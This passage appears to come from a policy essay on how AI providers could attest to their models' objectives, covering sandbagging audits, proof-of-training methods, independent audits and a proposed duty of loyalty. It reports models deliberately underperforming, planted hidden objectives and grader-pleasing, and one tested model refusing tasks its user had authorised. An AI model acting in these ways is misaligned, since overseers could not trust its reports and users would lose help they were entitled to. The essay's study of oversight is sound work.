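Auditors can also wrongly flag models. In a game that Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners looked for models that deliberately underperformed, and at first flagged all three that did not. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the success rates reported there don't show how often the investigator would flag a model without one.

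### What a provider could put its name to

If outsiders can't reliably find a hidden objective, a provider might offer evidence about how it trained the model or accept a duty towards its users.

| Proposal | What the provider or auditor attests | What could falsify it | In use now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | How the provider wants the model to behave | Internal instructions or a steady pattern of answers that contradict it | Yes, at OpenAI and Anthropic |
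| Commitment to data and procedure | Which files and training program the provider says it used | Evidence of data or steps outside the commitment | Research projects |
| Proof of training | That this data and procedure produced these weights | A step that gives a different result when someone repeats it | Prototypes on small models |
| Independent audit | What an auditor with internal access found by a certain date | Documents, tests or staff that contradict the finding | In a limited form |
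| Duty of loyalty | That the provider will put the user's interests first | An undisclosed conflict of interest | Not in the main assistants' consumer terms |

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its models, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Critics can quote these documents as a fixed standard, which makes a contradictory internal instruction more embarrassing. However, the documents describe only the stated objective. A single answer that departs from them could be an honest error, and even a consistent departure could result from training that went wrong.

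### Proving what went into training

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced "Proof-of-Training-Data", which they define as any procedure by which a developer can convince a checker that certain data produced a set of weights. One of their methods uses the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. A checker with saved copies of the model can test whether a passage had this effect at the point in training when the developer says it was used.

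The trace shows that declared data went into training, but the developer may have added something else. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to rule this out by recording the whole run. After each update, their software computes short fingerprints of the model and of the data used in that step, and adds them to a signed chain. It then repeats a random sample of the steps to check whether the declared data and procedure give the recorded result.

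If a developer slips in k undeclared steps and the software repeats each step with probability p, the chance that none of them comes up is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If each undeclared step has a 1% chance of being caught, 300 such steps would all escape detection about 5% of the time, but 20 would escape 82% of the time. This argument is simplified. The fingerprints add protection because a change to the weights that avoids them has to alter many numbers at once, which is harder to hide in a few steps.

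On a model with 2 billion parameters, the recording made training at most 19% longer. That model is about 200 times smaller than the one in Anthropic's FlashProve test. The method also assumes that the developer can't forge the output of a disguised program running on the developer's own machines, which is a strong assumption when the developer is the suspect.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training would avoid that assumption, but they are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, each update of a 2-billion-parameter model would take about three minutes, and a training run has many thousands of updates. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a more flexible design. The developer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced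 the weights. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as how often Brand A appears in the preferred answers.

Parikh's results suggest that such a count could be near zero even for a model that strongly favours certain brands. Somebody also has to read the data, as with a committed system prompt, because the proof would be valid even if a sponsor had paid for some of the data.

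### Auditors inside the company

An auditor with internal access could read the data and ask who had chosen it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

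Developers usually give auditors access under private contracts and can influence an audit's timing, its scope and what the public gets to read. The developer may also pay the auditor, an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues want replaced or made subject to strict independence rules. Findings go out of date within days or weeks when the developer changes the model or the software around it.

Their proposal is about safety and security. It covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction, but paid recommendations don't fit easily under any of these. An auditor who followed it closely might examine a model's behaviour without reading the advertising contracts. To test OpenAI's promise of answer independence, an audit would have to cover those contracts, the grading instructions used in training, and the targets set for staff.

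### A duty of loyalty

A lawyer or trustee must put a client's interests ahead of their own and avoid conflicts between the two. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that AI developers owe the same duty of loyalty to people who rely on an assistant over time. A trustee who invests a client's money in a business the trustee profits from has breached that duty even if the investment succeeds. On this view, a provider that lets revenue shape its training decisions is also in breach, whether or not any user got worse advice.

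This would make the conflict itself the violation, so nobody would need to know what the assistant would have said without the sponsor, which is the hardest problem in proving paid influence.

Under Lange's account, a provider must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement targets from those who design training, and by keeping a reviewable record of the reasons for each decision. If neither is possible, it must stop the activity. In these terms, Anthropic tries to eliminate the conflict created by advertising by refusing ads, while OpenAI tries to neutralise it with a separate ad system. Neither solution is complete, since even a company without advertisers profits when users come back.

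Lawyers have made related arguments about AI agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) treats secret company instructions that conflict with the user's as a possible breach of loyalty. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent can be helpful and still disloyal, and mentions Daydream, a shopping service that takes a 20% commission. But agency law developed to restrain people tempted to serve themselves, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents serve themselves. When payment is hidden, the provider is the one tempted, so it makes more sense to place the duty there, as Lange does.

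No duty of loyalty currently binds the main assistants. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that fiduciary duty does not extend to conversational AI. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted duties of loyalty. Lawmakers seem to have other priorities. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three American advocacy groups, would make providers liable for injuries and stop them using chats to choose ads, but it contains no duty of loyalty. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc) has columns for independent audits and advertising restrictions but none for loyalty.

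A provider could accept the duty by contract. Greenwood proposes terms specific enough to test, such as a promise to disclose any seller's payment that influences a recommendation. Companies that sell software to law firms already accept limited duties of this kind, because the firms have to protect their clients' confidences. Greenwood wrote the report for the Loyal Agents project, in which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports are developing shopping and service agents meant to act for the consumer.

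Greenwood tested whether GPT-4o mini would comply with such a contract in 47 scenarios. The model passed 40 of them. Only three scenarios tested whether a seller's payment influenced its decision, and it passed all three, but that is too few to support any general conclusion. It failed some of the others because it was too cautious and refused tasks the user had authorised.

### Can anyone attest an objective?

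There is a serious argument that no one can attest to a model's objective. An attestation has to be about something a checker can examine, such as a file, a training step or a contract, but a claim about an objective is about what the model would do in situations nobody has tried. As Højmark and colleagues explain, a model that pursues its grader's approval and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so more tests of that kind can't distinguish them. Looking inside the model might, but the 2026 benchmarks show that auditors still often miss goals that researchers planted. A provider that certifies its model as free of hidden preferences is therefore only making a promise, even if it can prove how the model was trained.

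The argument is right about objectives, but the dog owner mostly wants to know whether somebody paid, which depends on what companies and their staff did. A payment usually leaves evidence of an agreement, a transfer of money or something else of value, and an instruction to whoever changed the training. An auditor can look for these without having to determine the model's objectives.

Several weak checks can also deter a payment that none of them would deter alone. In the earlier example, a provider offered $10 million would refuse if it had at least a 20% chance of a $50 million fine. Suppose an audit of the model has an 8% chance of exposing the deal, a check of the training records 6%, and an examination of the accounts 10%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

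1 − 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.90 ≈ 22%

The expected fine is then about $11 million, and the deal no longer pays.

The checks can also strengthen one another. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing by questioning the models until they knew whom the loyalty served, and a provider's contracts would give an auditor a list of companies to test for. OpenAI's list would be long, but an auditor could sensibly start with the companies that pay it the most.

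The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the checks fail independently. A sponsor that paid in discounted computing power instead of a fee could escape the examination of the accounts and also stay off the auditor's list. The fine depends on a law or contract that makes the hidden payment an offence, and on an auditor with a duty to report it.

Fines would do little about preferences that nobody paid for. If an auditor finds that a model favours Brand A but the provider has no contract with it, the most likely explanation may be the kind of accident Parikh found. The provider could retrain the model, but it would first have to decide which brands a neutral assistant should recommend.
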